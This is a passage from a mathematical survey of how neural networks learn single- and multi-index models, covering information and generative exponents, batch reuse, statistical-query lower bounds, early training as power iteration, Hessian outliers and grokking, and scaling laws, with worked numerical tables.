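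The effect of reuse is less clear for full-batch gradient flow, which uses all the data continuously with infinitely small steps. The best upper bounds known to Tsiolis and colleagues still depend on the information exponent, and they take this as a sign that step size matters. Dandi and colleagues expect reuse to help gradient flow on a fixed dataset too. Their view seems more plausible, because small steps on the same examples add up over a long run, while the analysis by Tsiolis and colleagues allows only a fixed number of steps per batch. The weaker bounds may also reflect the method of proof. *Full-Batch Gradient Descent Outperforms One-Pass SGD* (2026) attributes them to proofs that control the error in the gradient at all possible weights at once. It also establishes an advantage for full-batch training with a quadratic activation, where one pass needs about d log d samples.

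### How far label transformations can go

The CSQ bound has a counterpart for SQ algorithms, which can average any function of x and y. In the CSQ argument, the similarity between two candidate targets whose hidden directions have overlap m is the sum of αⱼ²mʲ. Damian and colleagues (2024) replace αⱼ² with λⱼ², the mean square of E[hⱼ(z) | y], and the sum then begins at degree k* instead of k. Since m is about 1/√d for random directions, an SQ algorithm with polynomially many queries needs about d^{k*/2} samples. At least order d samples are necessary in any case.

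At d = 1000, ignoring constants and logarithms, the rates compare as follows:

| Link function | k | k* | Single pass | Two steps per example | SQ bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h₃ | 3 | 1 | 10⁶ | 10³ | 10³ |
| h₄ | 4 | 2 | 10⁹ | 10³ | 10³ |
| h₅ | 5 | 1 | 10¹² | 10³ | 10³ |
| z² exp(−z²) | 4 | 4 | 10⁹ | 10⁹ | 10⁶ |

As with the CSQ bound, converting a query's allowed error into a number of samples is a heuristic step. The argument also concerns detection, the task of distinguishing the data from data whose labels are independent of the inputs. Damian and colleagues support the rate with a second lower bound, for low-degree polynomial tests, and with an algorithm that finds the direction u from about d^{k*/2} samples. The algorithm transforms the labels, condenses the degree-k* correlations into a matrix or vector that gives a first estimate of u, and then refines that estimate. Some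 algorithms outside the SQ class do better on particular targets. For example, lattice reduction can exploit periodic link functions when the labels have no noise.

Noise can also make learning harder. The SQ bound contains a factor 1/λ², where λ² is the mean square at degree k*, and noisy labels can make λ small. *A Noise Sensitivity Exponent Controls Large Statistical-to-Computational Gaps* (2026) shows that strong noise can create a large gap between the number of samples that contain enough information and the number that efficient algorithms need, even when k* is at most 2.

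### Matching the bound with a neural network

For k* of 3 or more, two steps per example leave a gap between d^{k*−1} and d^{k*/2}. Chen and colleagues close it with a gradient method that combines a label transformation with a form of smoothing. For each neuron with weight vector w, the method

1. makes many copies of w, each a normalized sum of γw and a random unit vector, with γ about d^{−1/4}
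2. computes the gradient at every copy on a fresh batch
3. averages these gradients and moves w along the result.

Averaging cancels most of the gradient noise, as with the smoothed loss in the last section. For k* = 4, the typical length of the gradient on one example falls from about √d to about d^{−1/4}, or from 32 to 0.2 when d is about 1,000.

This cancellation requires that the activation have no low-degree Hermite components, since these would add noise but no signal. Two steps on the same example tend to create such components, so batch reuse may not reach the optimal rate when k* is at least 3. Chen and colleagues instead use the activation h_{k*} and a loss designed to transform the labels. They need to know k* but not the link function.

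With about log d neurons and log d rounds, the method aligns a constant fraction of the neurons with u using d^{k*/2} samples, or d samples if k* = 1, up to logarithmic factors. It requires a lot of computation because the theorem uses on the order of d^{(k*+1)/2} copies per neuron, which is about 30 million for k* = 4 and d = 1000. One can think of the copies as a very wide network whose neurons share gradients.

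Chen and colleagues tested the rate on the link function z² exp(−z²) with label noise of variance 0.5, using 15 neurons, 500 copies of each, and dimensions d from 32 to 499. They measured how many samples a given accuracy required and fitted a power of d. The fitted exponents were between 1.82 and 1.97, close to the predicted 2. Since this link function also has information exponent 4, they left the labels untransformed, so the experiment tests the averaging over copies but not the label transformation.

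Fewer samples are enough if u is sparse. If only q of its coordinates are nonzero, with q well below √d, a modified method needs about q^{k*} samples, and Chen and colleagues prove an SQ lower bound of the same order, up to logarithms. The difficulty is finding the nonzero coordinates. Random sparse copies rarely share a nonzero coordinate with u, and using them would multiply the number of samples by d/q². The method therefore uses d neurons and includes coordinate j in every copy of neuron j, so that for about q of the neurons, all the copies share a nonzero coordinate with u.

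With q = 10, k* = 4 and d = 1000, the rate is 10⁴ instead of 10⁶. However, the theorem's sample count also includes a factor of (log q)^{3k*}, about 22,000 here, so the gain is certain only at much larger dimensions.

### A second step in a wide network

The results so far concern networks whose width is small or whose neurons hardly interact. Moniri and Hassani study reuse at linear width, where n, d and the width m grow in fixed ratios. After a first step of size η₁, neuron j receives the input wⱼ·x + η₁c₁aⱼ(b̂·x), where b̂ is the average of yx, as before. Expanding s′ in the second piece shows that the second gradient contains the directions

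bᵢ = the average of y(b̂·x)^i x, for i = 0, 1, 2 and so on.

The direction b₀ is again an estimate of the target's linear part, and the others are new. If the two step sizes are m^{α₁} and m^{α₂}, with both exponents below 1/2, the term in bᵢ changes the weight matrix by an amount of order m^{α₂ − i(1/2 − α₁)}. The number of new directions that do not fade as m grows is therefore

⌊α₂/(1/2 − α₁)⌋,

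up to a maximum of one less than the degree of the activation. With both exponents equal to 0.2 the second step adds nothing new, with 0.3 it adds one direction, and with 0.4 it adds four. If α₁ + α₂ is below 1/2 and both steps use the same data, they have the same effect as a single step of size η₁ + η₂.

Whether the new directions have anything to do with the target depends on the data in the second step. When xᵢ was already in the first batch, b̂ contains the term yᵢxᵢ/n, and b̂·xᵢ therefore contains about (d/n)yᵢ. For the target h₃(u·x), which has no linear part, the rest of b̂·xᵢ is independent noise. In the large-d limit, the inner product of b₂ with u is then

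(d/n)² E[y³z] = 22.0 (d/n)²,

with the same moment as in the expansion for one example. The direction b₁ is no help here, because E[y²z] is zero. On a fresh batch, b̂·x contains only the noise, and the inner product of every bᵢ with u tends to zero. The factor (d/n)² also shows that, at fixed step sizes, the signal in b₂ fades when n is much larger than d, because each example then has little influence on the first step.

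Moniri and Hassani checked this with d = 14,000, n = 40,000, 20,000 neurons, tanh activation, α₁ = 0.3 and α₂ = 0.4. After the second step on reused data, two singular values were outliers. The formula allows two new directions, but the term in b₁ vanishes because tanh is odd, which leaves b̂ and b₂. The second singular vector aligned with u on reused data but not on fresh data. These results describe the weight matrix and do not bound the test error.

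Whether fresh batches fail also depends on the target. The theorem covers sums of functions that each depend on one direction. For a staircase such as x₁ + x₁x₂, the first step finds the first axis, and y(b̂·x)x then has a nonzero average along the second axis, even on new examples.

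## Several hidden directions with nearly d samples

Using each example for two gradient steps reduces the number of samples needed to nearly d when there is one hidden direction. When there are several, a network can find one of them with nearly d samples and still predict badly, because it also needs the rest of the hidden subspace.

### How a network can miss a direction

When the target is x₁² + 0.8x₂² and a neuron's weights are still small, its overlaps with the two axes both grow exponentially, but the overlap with the first axis grows faster, wherever the neuron started. If this goes on for long, every neuron points along the first axis, and adding neurons does not help.

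The starting point matters more when the directions are equally strong and the target has parts of degree 3 or higher. In *Learning Gaussian Multi-Index Models with Gradient Flow*, Şimşek, Bendjeddou and Hsu (2024) study a sum of k copies of one link function along k directions. They use exact gradients and a loss that depends only on correlation with the target, so each neuron trains independently. If the directions are perpendicular, each neuron converges to the nearest direction, and about k log k neurons are enough to find them all. For k = 2, eight randomly initialized neurons have less than a 1 percent chance of missing a direction.

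When the hidden directions are not perpendicular, a neuron can settle at their average instead of finding one of them. Şimşek and colleagues prove that if every pair of the k directions has the same overlap β, the average turns from a saddle point into a minimum of the loss when β exceeds c/(c + k). For the link function h_p, a short calculation gives c = p − 2. With two directions and h₄, the threshold is 1/2, so a neuron can settle halfway between directions less than 60 degrees apart. In their simulations, neurons got stuck at the average.

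A flexible output layer can help. In *On Learning Gaussian Multi-index Models with Gradient Flow*, Bietti, Bruna and Pillaud-Vivien (2023) continuously refit the link function, infinitely faster than the learned directions move. Gradient flow then finds the whole hidden subspace, passing near one saddle point after another. If the link function is instead fixed at its true form, gradient flow can get trapped with high probability. Both papers assume unlimited data, so they don't determine how many samples are needed to learn several directions.

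### The generative leap

*The Generative Leap* (Damian, Lee and Bruna, 2025) extends the generative exponent to several directions. A learner that has already found a subspace S of the hidden directions can treat the projection of x on S as part of the label. Let k(S) be the smallest k ≥ 1 for which some function of this enlarged label correlates with a degree-k Hermite polynomial in the remaining directions. The procedure starts with S empty, adds all the directions that appear at degree k(S), and repeats until none are left. The generative leap k* is the largest k(S) over these steps.

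Damian and colleagues prove that tests based on low-degree polynomials of the data need about d^{k*/2} samples. They also give an algorithm that finds the whole subspace from on the order of max(d, d^{k*/2}) samples. Every polynomial has k* at most 2, so on the order of d samples suffice for a fixed target and accuracy. They note that an algorithm from 2020 had already achieved this for polynomials.

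Their algorithm finds each group of directions from the top eigenvectors of the matrix

average over pairs i ≠ j of K(yᵢ, yⱼ) φ(xᵢ)φ(xⱼ)ᵀ.

Here φ(x) is the d × d^{k−1} matrix of Hermite products of degree k, and K is a kernel that compares two labels. Using K amounts to averaging over infinitely many label transformations, so the learner does not need to know which one works. After each round, K also compares the projections on the directions found so far. When k is large, including the pairs with i = j would increase the number of samples needed, for example from d² to d^{7/3} when k = 4.

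Some functions have a leap above 2. For example, the sign of z₁z₂⋯z_r has leap r, so learning it takes about d^{r/2} samples. But after almost any linear change of variables within the hidden subspace, the leap of such a function is at most 2.

### Early training as power iteration

The spectral algorithm is designed for multi-index models. Zhang and colleagues show that gradient descent on a two-layer network can do nearly as well, because its early steps resemble power iteration, which finds a matrix's leading eigenvector by repeatedly multiplying a vector by the matrix.

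Their network starts with an output of exactly zero, as in the one-step procedure, and with very short hidden weight vectors. The activation s is smooth, with s′(0) = 0 and s″(0) = 1. Let ℓ′(t, y) be the derivative of the loss with respect to the prediction t. The gradient for neuron j is

(aⱼ/n) Σᵢ ℓ′(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) s′(wⱼ·xᵢ) xᵢ.

While the weights are tiny, f(xᵢ) is almost zero and s′(wⱼ·xᵢ) is almost wⱼ·xᵢ. The gradient is then close to aⱼMₙwⱼ, where

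Mₙ = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ′(0, yᵢ) xᵢxᵢᵀ.

Weight decay is again strong enough to erase the old weights at every step. Each step therefore replaces wⱼ with −ηaⱼMₙwⱼ, and after T steps the weight vector is a multiple of the initial vector with Mₙ applied T times. The last step is much larger than the others and brings the weights to a useful length. The second stage draws new biases and fits the output weights to fresh examples.

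With unlimited data, Mₙ becomes M = E[ℓ′(0, y)xxᵀ]. If ℓ′(0, y) averages to zero, as the theorem requires, M is zero on every direction outside the hidden subspace. For the squared loss, M is a multiple of the average Hessian H, and a single step reduces to the one-step procedure, which needs d² samples.

### When to stop

Scale the loss so that the largest eigenvalue of M is 1, and let the smallest nonzero one be 1/κ. With n samples, Mₙ differs from M by a random matrix of size about √(d/n). Each step multiplies the weakest hidden component of a neuron by 1/κ and the noise by at most about √(d/n). The hidden component starts at only 1/√d of the neuron's length, so it overtakes the noise after T steps if

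κ^{−T}/√d > (d/n)^{T/2}, or n > κ²d^{1+1/T}.

One step needs about d² samples, two need about d^{1.5}, and ten need about d^{1.1}. But more steps widen the gap between strong and weak directions.

Suppose that d = 1000 and that M has the eigenvalues 1 and 0.8. Let the noise be 0.3, which corresponds to about 11,000 samples if we ignore constants. A typical neuron starts with an overlap of 0.032 with each direction:

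| Steps | Stronger direction | Weaker direction | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.032 | 0.032 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.032 | 0.025 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.032 | 0.016 | 0.027 |
| 5 | 0.032 | 0.010 | 0.002 |
| 40 | 0.032 | 0.000004 | Negligible |

After three steps, the noise is still larger than the weaker component. After five, it is much smaller than both components, and neurons that started at different points still have different directions within the plane. After 40 steps, the weaker component is about 10⁻⁴ times the stronger one, and the neurons lie almost on a single line. The learner would need about 1.6 million samples to bring the weaker component above the noise in one step.

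Sampling error is another reason to stop early. It slightly tilts the leading eigenvector of Mₙ, so part of each neuron's component along the weaker direction is a fixed multiple of its component along the stronger one. This part doesn't help the neurons point in different directions. Relative to the stronger component, it stays the same size, while the useful part shrinks by a factor of κ per step. Keeping the useful part larger than this error takes on the order of dκ^{2T} samples, up to a factor of T² log d in the proof.

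### The theorem

For a polynomial target of fixed degree p with r hidden directions, Zhang and colleagues assume that M has rank r and that the number of steps T grows more slowly than log d. The first stage then needs on the order of

d log d · T²κ^{2T} + κ²d^{1+1/T}

samples. With suitable settings and an activation that can represent powers efficiently, the test loss is, with high probability, at most of order

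κ^{4pT} (log d)^{4p+1} (1/√m + 1/√n).

The factor κ^{4pT} reflects the second stage's task of undoing the shrinkage of the weaker directions.

Taking T close to √(log d/log κ) balances the two terms in the sample size. The number of samples is then d^{1+o(1)}, the width is d^{o(1)} and the total computation is d^{2+o(1)}, where o(1) tends to zero as d grows. The network has to train for more than a constant number of steps to get this rate.

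The exponent approaches 1 slowly. Its main part is 1 + 2√(log κ/log d), which for κ = 1.25 is 1.36 at d = 1000 and 1.25 at d = 10⁶. At d = 1000, ignoring constants, the sample-size condition gives:

| Steps T | κ = 1 | κ = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 1.6 million |
| 2 | 59,000 | 120,000 |
| 3 | 72,000 | 250,000 |
| 5 | 180,000 | 1.6 million |

The column κ = 1 applies to the standard example x₁²x₂²/3, whose average Hessian has two equal eigenvalues. A second step saves a factor of about 17 there. For κ = 1.25, two steps is also the best choice in the table, although five worked well in the example with 11,000 samples. The difference comes mostly from the factor T² log d, so the theorem is a poor guide to the best stopping time at this size.

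The condition on the initial weights is also strict. With four neurons and 100,000 samples at d = 1000, the weights must have length below about 10⁻¹⁴. Zhang and colleagues believe that a network whose layers train together can find a good stopping time by itself, but do not prove it.

They tested ordinary training on (x₁² + x₂²/2)/√2.5, using four neurons with the activation t² and the Adam optimizer, a common variant of SGD. For each d, they looked for the smallest α such that d^α samples brought the test error below a threshold. This exponent fell as d grew, for all three thresholds. The decline is consistent with needing C·d samples, since C·d equals d^α with α = 1 + log C/log d, but it is also consistent with needing a few extra logarithmic factors.

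### The loss function transforms the labels

The rank condition is the main restriction. With the squared loss, it is the same condition on H as in the one-step theorem, and h₄(x₁) + h₄(x₂) violates it because H is zero. Other losses replace y with a different function of y, ℓ′(0, y). The Huber loss is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones, so its derivative caps large labels, which is enough to give M rank 2 for this target.

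Gradient descent takes repeated steps on the same batch here, but n is much larger than d, so the powers of the label from the last section have almost no effect. The label transformation has to come from the loss.

In simulations on h₄(x₁) + h₄(x₂) with d between 200 and 500, Zhang and colleagues trained four neurons with a cosine activation. With the squared loss, the neurons stayed unaligned even at 80 samples per dimension. With the Huber loss, the best alignment rose from near 0 to near 1 at about 20 samples per dimension. But they recorded only the highest overlap between any neuron and either axis, so the experiment shows that the network found at least one direction, but not whether it found both.

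Replacing the squared loss with the Huber loss does not make every polynomial learnable this way. Both losses depend only on the size of the error, so ℓ′(0, y) is an odd function of y. If the target is also odd, as h₃(x₁) + h₃(x₂) is, then ℓ′(0, y) changes sign when x does, while xxᵀ stays the same, so M is zero. Learning such a target this way would require transforming the labels first, for example by squaring them, or using a loss that treats positive and negative errors differently.

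### The staircase exception

For some targets, no transformation of the labels gives M full rank, even though the generative leap is at most 2. A special case of an example from Damian and colleagues is

y = z₁² + z₂² + sign(z₁z₂z₃).

The label does not depend on the size of z₃, and it stays the same if the signs of z₁ and z₃, or of z₂ and z₃, are flipped together. So no function of y alone correlates with z₃, z₃² − 1, z₁z₃ or z₂z₃. Once the learner knows z₁ and z₂, it can subtract their squares from the label and recover the sign of z₃.

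This is a staircase like those of Abbe and colleagues, except that no transformation of the labels removes it. The spectral algorithm can learn such a target because each round uses the directions already found. The first stage of Zhang and colleagues' method cannot, because the network's output stays near zero and its gradients never use what the neurons have learned. Zhang and colleagues exclude these targets and say it is unclear how to extend their result to them.

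Even for the spectral algorithm, the constant in front of d can be large. With r directions instead of three, the first round finds the span of z₁, …, z_{r−1} but not the individual axes, because rotating the axes within that span doesn't change the sum of squares. The sign term depends on the individual axes. Damian and colleagues conjecture that such a target needs at least about d·exp(r) samples.

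### Easy and hard directions

Montanari and Wang, who let n grow in proportion to d, train the hidden weights by gradient descent on the full dataset and keep the output weights and biases fixed. Their analysis starts by splitting the hidden subspace in two. The hard subspace is the largest subspace U such that, given the label and the hidden coordinates outside U, the average of z along U is always zero. The directions perpendicular to it are easy:

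| Target | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| x₁²x₂² | None | x₁, x₂ |
| x₁²x₂ | x₂ | x₁ |
| h₃(x₁) + h₃(x₂) | x₁ + x₂ | x₁ − x₂ |
| x₁ + x₁x₂ | x₁, x₂ | None |

A number of samples proportional to d is usually enough to learn the hard directions, so "hard" here does not refer to computational complexity. *Fundamental Computational Limits of Weak Learnability in High-Dimensional Multi-Index Models* (2025) calls the directions closest to the easy ones "trivial". Hard directions usually come from a symmetry, such as a target that stays the same when x₁ changes sign or when x₁ and x₂ are swapped. *A Noise Sensitivity Exponent Controls Large Statistical-to-Computational Gaps* stresses that such symmetries are common, whereas most targets with a generative exponent above 2 depend on exact cancellations that a small change destroys.

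Dandi and colleagues show, in their work on reused batches, that a constant number of gradient steps can give the network a constant overlap with every easy direction under suitable conditions. Montanari and Wang prove that a constant number of steps is never enough to do this for the hard directions, which extends the negative result for even link functions. The network overfits somewhat during these steps, even when it has no easy direction to learn.

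### A negative eigenvalue starts the learning

What happens next depends on the Hessian of the training loss, the matrix of its second derivatives with respect to the hidden weights. An eigenvector with a negative eigenvalue is a direction in which the loss curves downwards, so gradient descent amplifies any small movement along it. For a wide network, the part of the Hessian belonging to neuron j is approximately a multiple of

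(1/n) Σᵢ ℓ′(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) s″(wⱼ·xᵢ + bⱼ) xᵢxᵢᵀ.

When the weights and biases are zero and s″(0) = 1, this is the matrix Mₙ of Zhang and colleagues. After some training, the coefficients in the sum also depend on what the network has fitted. The matrix is then difficult to analyse because the same data determine both the network and the Hessian.

Most of its eigenvalues fill a continuous band. Montanari and Wang prove that after t steps there is a numerically computable threshold for n/d. Above this threshold, at least one negative eigenvalue separates from the lower end of the band, and its eigenvector has a constant overlap with the hard subspace. Below it, none of the lowest eigenvectors has such an overlap. The proof covers a single neuron and the limit of very wide networks. It also covers the limit of large t if d goes to infinity first and training converges.

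Their test case is noiseless phase retrieval with the Huber loss, described earlier, where a single neuron learns z² along one hidden direction. With the GeLU activation, a smooth relative of ReLU, the threshold rises from about 4.35 samples per dimension at the start to 5.85 after ten steps, and extrapolation gives a limit of about 6.05. With an activation that is quadratic near zero and levels off further out, it rises from 2.0 to about 3.6. In this example, the network's early overfitting makes the hidden direction harder to detect.

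The simulations agree with these limits. Gradient descent began to succeed at about 6 samples per dimension for GeLU and about 3.6 for the other activation, while the best known algorithms need only 0.5. At d = 1000, that is about 6,000 samples for the GeLU neuron and 500 for the best known algorithms. When the GeLU neuron started from the estimate of an optimal spectral method, it needed about a fifth as many samples as from a random start.

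The gap arises because the Hessian weights each example by an amount that depends on the loss, the activation and the training so far. A spectral method uses the same kind of matrix, but its weights can be chosen to make the hidden direction as easy as possible to detect. The gap is therefore a constant factor that depends on the choice of network.

Wider networks may need fewer samples. With five GeLU neurons, the transition fell to about 3.5 samples per dimension. When the width grew in proportion to d, from 4 neurons at d = 400 to 12 at d = 1200, the transition rose slightly. The theory does not cover a fixed number of neurons greater than one, and it is an open question whether the threshold keeps falling as networks get wider.

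### From the eigenvalue to a late drop in test error

The theorems describe the Hessian after a number of steps that does not grow with d, but learning a hard direction takes on the order of log d steps. Montanari and Wang assume that the Hessian keeps the same structure over that time. They base this hypothesis on a heuristic argument, and proving it is an open problem. The predicted threshold for learning therefore rests on the simulations as well as the theorems.

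The same picture accounts for grokking, a delayed drop in test error after the training error has already fallen. The network first overfits, and only later does the negative eigenvalue lead it to the hidden direction. Close to the threshold, that eigenvalue has barely left the band, so the delay should be long. Runs with a GeLU neuron at d = 5000 fit this account:

| n/d | When the overlap rises |
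|---|---|
| 5 | Not during the run |
| 10 | After about 300 steps |
| 15 | After about 100 steps |
| 50 | Quickly, with almost no gap between training and test error |

Two other activations, including ReLU, also showed the delay. In the run at n/d = 17.5 described earlier, finding the direction eventually brought the training and test losses together at about 0.6. The fit was still poor because one GeLU neuron cannot represent z², which grows equally for positive and negative z.

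### Comparing the guarantees

The two papers prove different things about similar training:

| | Zhang and colleagues | Montanari and Wang |
|---|---|---|
| Samples | d^{1+o(1)} | A computable multiple of d |
| Training | Layer by layer, from tiny weights | Hidden layer only, from weights of ordinary size |
| Steps covered by the proof | About √(log d) | Any fixed number |
| Directions | All r, if M has rank r | Hard directions appear in the Hessian, not necessarily all |
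| Test error | Tends to zero | No bound |

The extra factor d^{o(1)} in the sample size lets Zhang and colleagues keep every direction. When n is a fixed multiple of d, the noise level √(d/n) stays constant as d grows, and power iteration takes on the order of log d steps to overcome it. Over that many steps, a direction with a smaller eigenvalue shrinks relative to the strongest by a power of d. With slightly more samples, the noise level decreases as d grows, and √(log d) steps are enough. The weaker directions then shrink relative to the strongest by less than any fixed power of d, which the output layer can still correct.

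## When the number of hidden directions grows with the dimension

The guarantees for several directions treat r as a constant. If r grows like a power of d, the factors they omit can outweigh the ones they keep. For example, if r = √d, then r is about 32 at d = 1000. The term r^p in the one-step theorem becomes d^{p/2}, or 10¹² at degree 8, and the factor exp(r) that Damian and colleagues conjecture for some staircases is about 8 × 10¹³. Some of this growth is unavoidable, because a dense polynomial of degree 8 in 32 variables has 77 million coefficients.

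To make large r tractable, theorists assume that the target is a sum of functions of one direction each:

f(x) = (g₁(v₁·x) + … + g_r(v_r·x))/√r.

The vⱼ have length 1 and are perpendicular or nearly so. The factor 1/√r keeps the mean square of f near 1. With 32 directions and degree 8, it takes about 32,000 numbers to specify the directions and 288 to specify the link functions. The standard example x₁²x₂² is also a sum of fourth powers, but its directions are not all nearly perpendicular, so the theorems below do not cover it.

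### Learning many directions at once

*Learning sum of diverse features* (Oko, Song and colleagues, 2024) proves that layer-wise online SGD learns such a target to fixed accuracy from about r d^{k−1} samples. The link functions are unknown polynomials with the same information exponent k ≥ 3. Directions can overlap by at most about 1/r, and r can grow to about √d. For k = 3, d = 1000 and r = 32, r d^{k−1} is 3.2 × 10⁷, while a fixed kernel needs at least 10⁹ samples.

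The factor r comes from the weight of each direction. Suppose a direction enters the target with weight a, while the label keeps mean square 1. In the earlier calculation for online SGD, the drift falls from ηρ^{k−1} to aηρ^{k−1} and the noise stays the same. Reaching a constant overlap then takes d^{(k−2)/2}/(aη) steps. The accumulated noise stays below the initial overlap only if η is at most about a·d^{−k/2}, so the number of samples is about

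d^{k−1}/a².

With a = 1/√r, this is r d^{k−1}.

While a neuron's overlaps with the directions are small, each grows at a rate proportional to its own (k−1)th power, so the largest grows fastest and the neuron turns towards that direction. Directions whose link functions have smaller leading coefficients are harder to find. Suppose k = 3 and one link function has a leading coefficient half as large as the others. A neuron finds that link function's direction only if its initial overlap with it is at least twice its overlap with any other. Among r random overlaps, this has a probability of about r^{−4}. The theorem requires r^{C+1/2} neurons, up to logarithmic factors and factors that depend on the accuracy, where C is the ratio of the largest to the smallest leading coefficient, raised to the power 2/(k−2). In this example C is 4, so r = 32 requires about six million neurons.

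Many of these neurons are redundant. A penalty on the absolute values of the output weights selects the useful ones, so the second stage needs only slightly more than r samples at fixed accuracy. With the same penalty, refitting the output layer to a new target that uses only r′ of the learned directions takes about r′/ε² samples for error ε, whereas the transfer bound for a general polynomial on the subspace grows like r^p.

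Oko and colleagues trained 8,192 ReLU neurons on a sum of 16 copies of h₃ in 64 dimensions. After a million steps of online SGD, some neurons pointed almost exactly along a single hidden direction. A network in the lazy regime showed no such alignment.

### Transforming the labels helps less

Oko and colleagues prove a lower bound for learners that use only correlations with the label, which translates into about r d^{k/2} samples. By this measure, learning the sum is as hard as learning its r parts separately. The bound is strongest for errors of order 1/r. For a constant error, which a learner can reach without finding every direction, the bound weakens as the number of queries grows.

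Learners that can transform the labels face a more surprising obstacle. A single polynomial link function has generative exponent at most 2, so nearly d samples are enough to learn it alone. In a sum, however, the learner cannot transform one part by itself. Write the label as S + g(z)/√r, where S contains all the other directions, and expand a function T of the label:

T(S) + T′(S) g(z)/√r + T″(S) g(z)²/(2r) + …

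The power g^j now comes with a factor r^{−j/2}. If the first useful power is high, the signal is very faint.

Oko and colleagues show that such link functions exist. For any K and L, there is a nonzero polynomial g such that none of the powers g, g², …, g^K has a Hermite component of degree 1 to L. So when r is any fixed positive power of d, for any ρ we can choose g so that an SQ algorithm needs more than d^ρ samples. Their explicit example for K = L = 2 has degree 20.

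More ordinary link functions require fewer extra samples. *A Noise Sensitivity Exponent Controls Large Statistical-to-Computational Gaps* considers sums of r copies of an even function σ. Let ν be the smallest power for which σ^ν has a degree-2 Hermite component. About rd samples are enough in principle to tell the directions apart, but approximate message passing, the best of a broad class of iterative algorithms, needs about r^ν d. The directions not yet learned act as noise, which weakens the signal in the higher powers of σ.

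For h₄, ν = 2, so the two rates are 32,000 and about a million at d = 1000 and r = 32. Every polynomial of degree below 20 has ν at most 2, so larger values are rare. In the analysis, d goes to infinity before r becomes large, so the results do not directly cover r = √d.

### How a degree-2 part shortens the search

The rate r d^{k−1} depends only on the lowest degree in the link function. Ren and Lee (2024) show in *Learning Orthogonal Multi-Index Models* that this can be misleading when several degrees are present. They study perpendicular directions and a link function whose next term after degree 2 has degree L ≥ 3, such as h₂ + h₄.

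No method can recover the individual directions from h₂ alone, because the sum of (vⱼ·x)² depends only on the subspace they span. Online SGD needs about r d³ samples with h₄ alone but only d r³ with h₂ and h₄ together, or d r^{L−1} in general when h_L replaces h₄. At d = 1000 and r = 32, adding h₂ to h₄ reduces the number of samples from 3.2 × 10¹⁰ to 3.3 × 10⁷.

The degree-2 part multiplies a neuron's overlaps with all r directions by the same factor. The neuron therefore moves into the hidden subspace while the ratios between its overlaps stay nearly the same. Once it is there, a typical overlap is 1/√r instead of 1/√d, so the degree-L part amplifies a much larger starting value. The overlap that was largest at initialization is still the largest, and the neuron turns towards the corresponding direction.

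Removing the degree-2 part from the labels would lose this advantage. Oko and colleagues suggest removing it as a preprocessing step so that their theorem also covers link functions with lower exponents, and fitting the quadratic takes about d² samples.

### Abrupt learning and a smooth loss curve

When the directions have different weights, a network learns them at different times. *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks* (Ren, Nichani and colleagues, 2025) uses this to explain how the total loss can fall smoothly even though the network learns each direction suddenly. In large neural networks, the loss often falls as a power of training time, the amount of data or the number of parameters, a pattern known as a scaling law.

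Consider a neuron learning a·h₄(v·x) under gradient flow. While its overlap ρ with v is small,

dρ²/dt = 8aρ⁴, so ρ²(t) = 1/(1/ρ₀² − 8at).

The solution blows up at t = 1/(8aρ₀²). For a = 1 and ρ₀² = 1/1000, this happens at t = 125. ρ² has doubled to 0.002 halfway to that time, and it reaches 0.01 after 90 percent of the time and 0.1 after 99 percent. The loss therefore stays flat for a long time and then drops suddenly by an amount proportional to a².

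Now let direction j have weight j^{−β}, with β > 1/2, and suppose that one neuron learns each direction from the same initial overlap, without interference from the others. The network then learns direction j at time

t = j^β/(8ρ₀²).

The loss that remains comes from the later directions:

Σ q^{−2β} over q > j, which is about j^{1−2β}/(2β − 1).

Since j is proportional to t^{1/β}, the loss falls like

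t^{−(2β−1)/β}.

For β = 1, the exponent is −1. With d = 1000 and a large number of directions, the idealized calculation gives:

| Last direction learned | Time | Share of the initial loss left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 125 | 39% |
| 10 | 1,250 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 12,500 | 0.6% |

The individual drops become too small to see as j grows, so the curve looks smooth. A higher information exponent lengthens the unit of time but does not change the exponent of the scaling law.

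Ren and colleagues prove this behaviour for online SGD on the squared loss, with even link functions of information exponent at least 4 and perpendicular directions. Each neuron's output weight is the squared length of its hidden weight vector, so both layers train together. All weights start very small, and a neuron's weight vector becomes long only after it has aligned with a direction. The neuron then removes that direction from the error, much as deflation does for tensors, and the remaining neurons align with other directions. About r log r neurons can therefore find all r directions, even when the directions have very different weights. The layer-wise method of Oko and colleagues needs many more neurons in that case, because it trains each hidden neuron without accounting for what the others have learned.

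With m neurons, the network can learn m directions, up to a logarithmic factor, which leaves a loss of order m^{1−2β}. The best use of a computing budget m·t balances this loss against the loss left by limited training time. The optimal width then grows as the budget to the power 1/(1 + β), and the loss falls as the budget to the power −(2β − 1)/(1 + β). For β = 0.8, the loss exponent is −1/3. In simulations with d = 2048, 1,024 directions and exact gradients, the slope was slightly steeper than predicted, which Ren and colleagues attribute to the finite number of directions.

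The exponent for the number of samples is different, because weaker directions require smaller steps. By the formula d^{k−1}/a², learning direction j takes about j^{2β}d^{k−1} samples, and the loss after n samples is of order

(n/d^{k−1})^{−(2β−1)/(2β)},

up to powers of r. For β = 1, halving the loss takes four times as much data. This assumes that one chooses the step size for the available number of samples. Directions too weak to learn with that many samples do not need to be taken into account.

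The theorem covers far fewer directions than the simulation. As stated, it guarantees learning all r directions only when d exceeds about r²⁸ for equal weights, and d must be even larger for unequal weights. So r can grow only as a very small power of d.

### Quadratic networks

Information exponent 2 needs a different proof, because the directions interfere with one another from the start. Ben Arous, Erdogdu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning quadratic neural networks in high dimensions*, study sums of r terms j^{−β}h₂(vⱼ·x), where r can be any power of d below d itself. For quadratic activations, the matrix that records how the neurons overlap with the hidden directions satisfies a differential equation that preserves order, so if one starting matrix is larger than another, it stays larger. One can therefore bound the real trajectory above and below by two simpler ones in which the directions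 evolve separately.

The network again learns the directions one after another, the jth at a time proportional to j^β. For β > 1/2, the loss falls with training time with the same exponent, −(2β − 1)/β, until it reaches the limit set by the width. The number of samples depends on how quickly the weights decay:

| Weights j^{−β} | Samples for online SGD, up to logarithms |
|---|---|
| β > 1/2 | d |
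| 0 < β < 1/2 | d r^{1+β} |
| β = 0 (equal weights) | d r |

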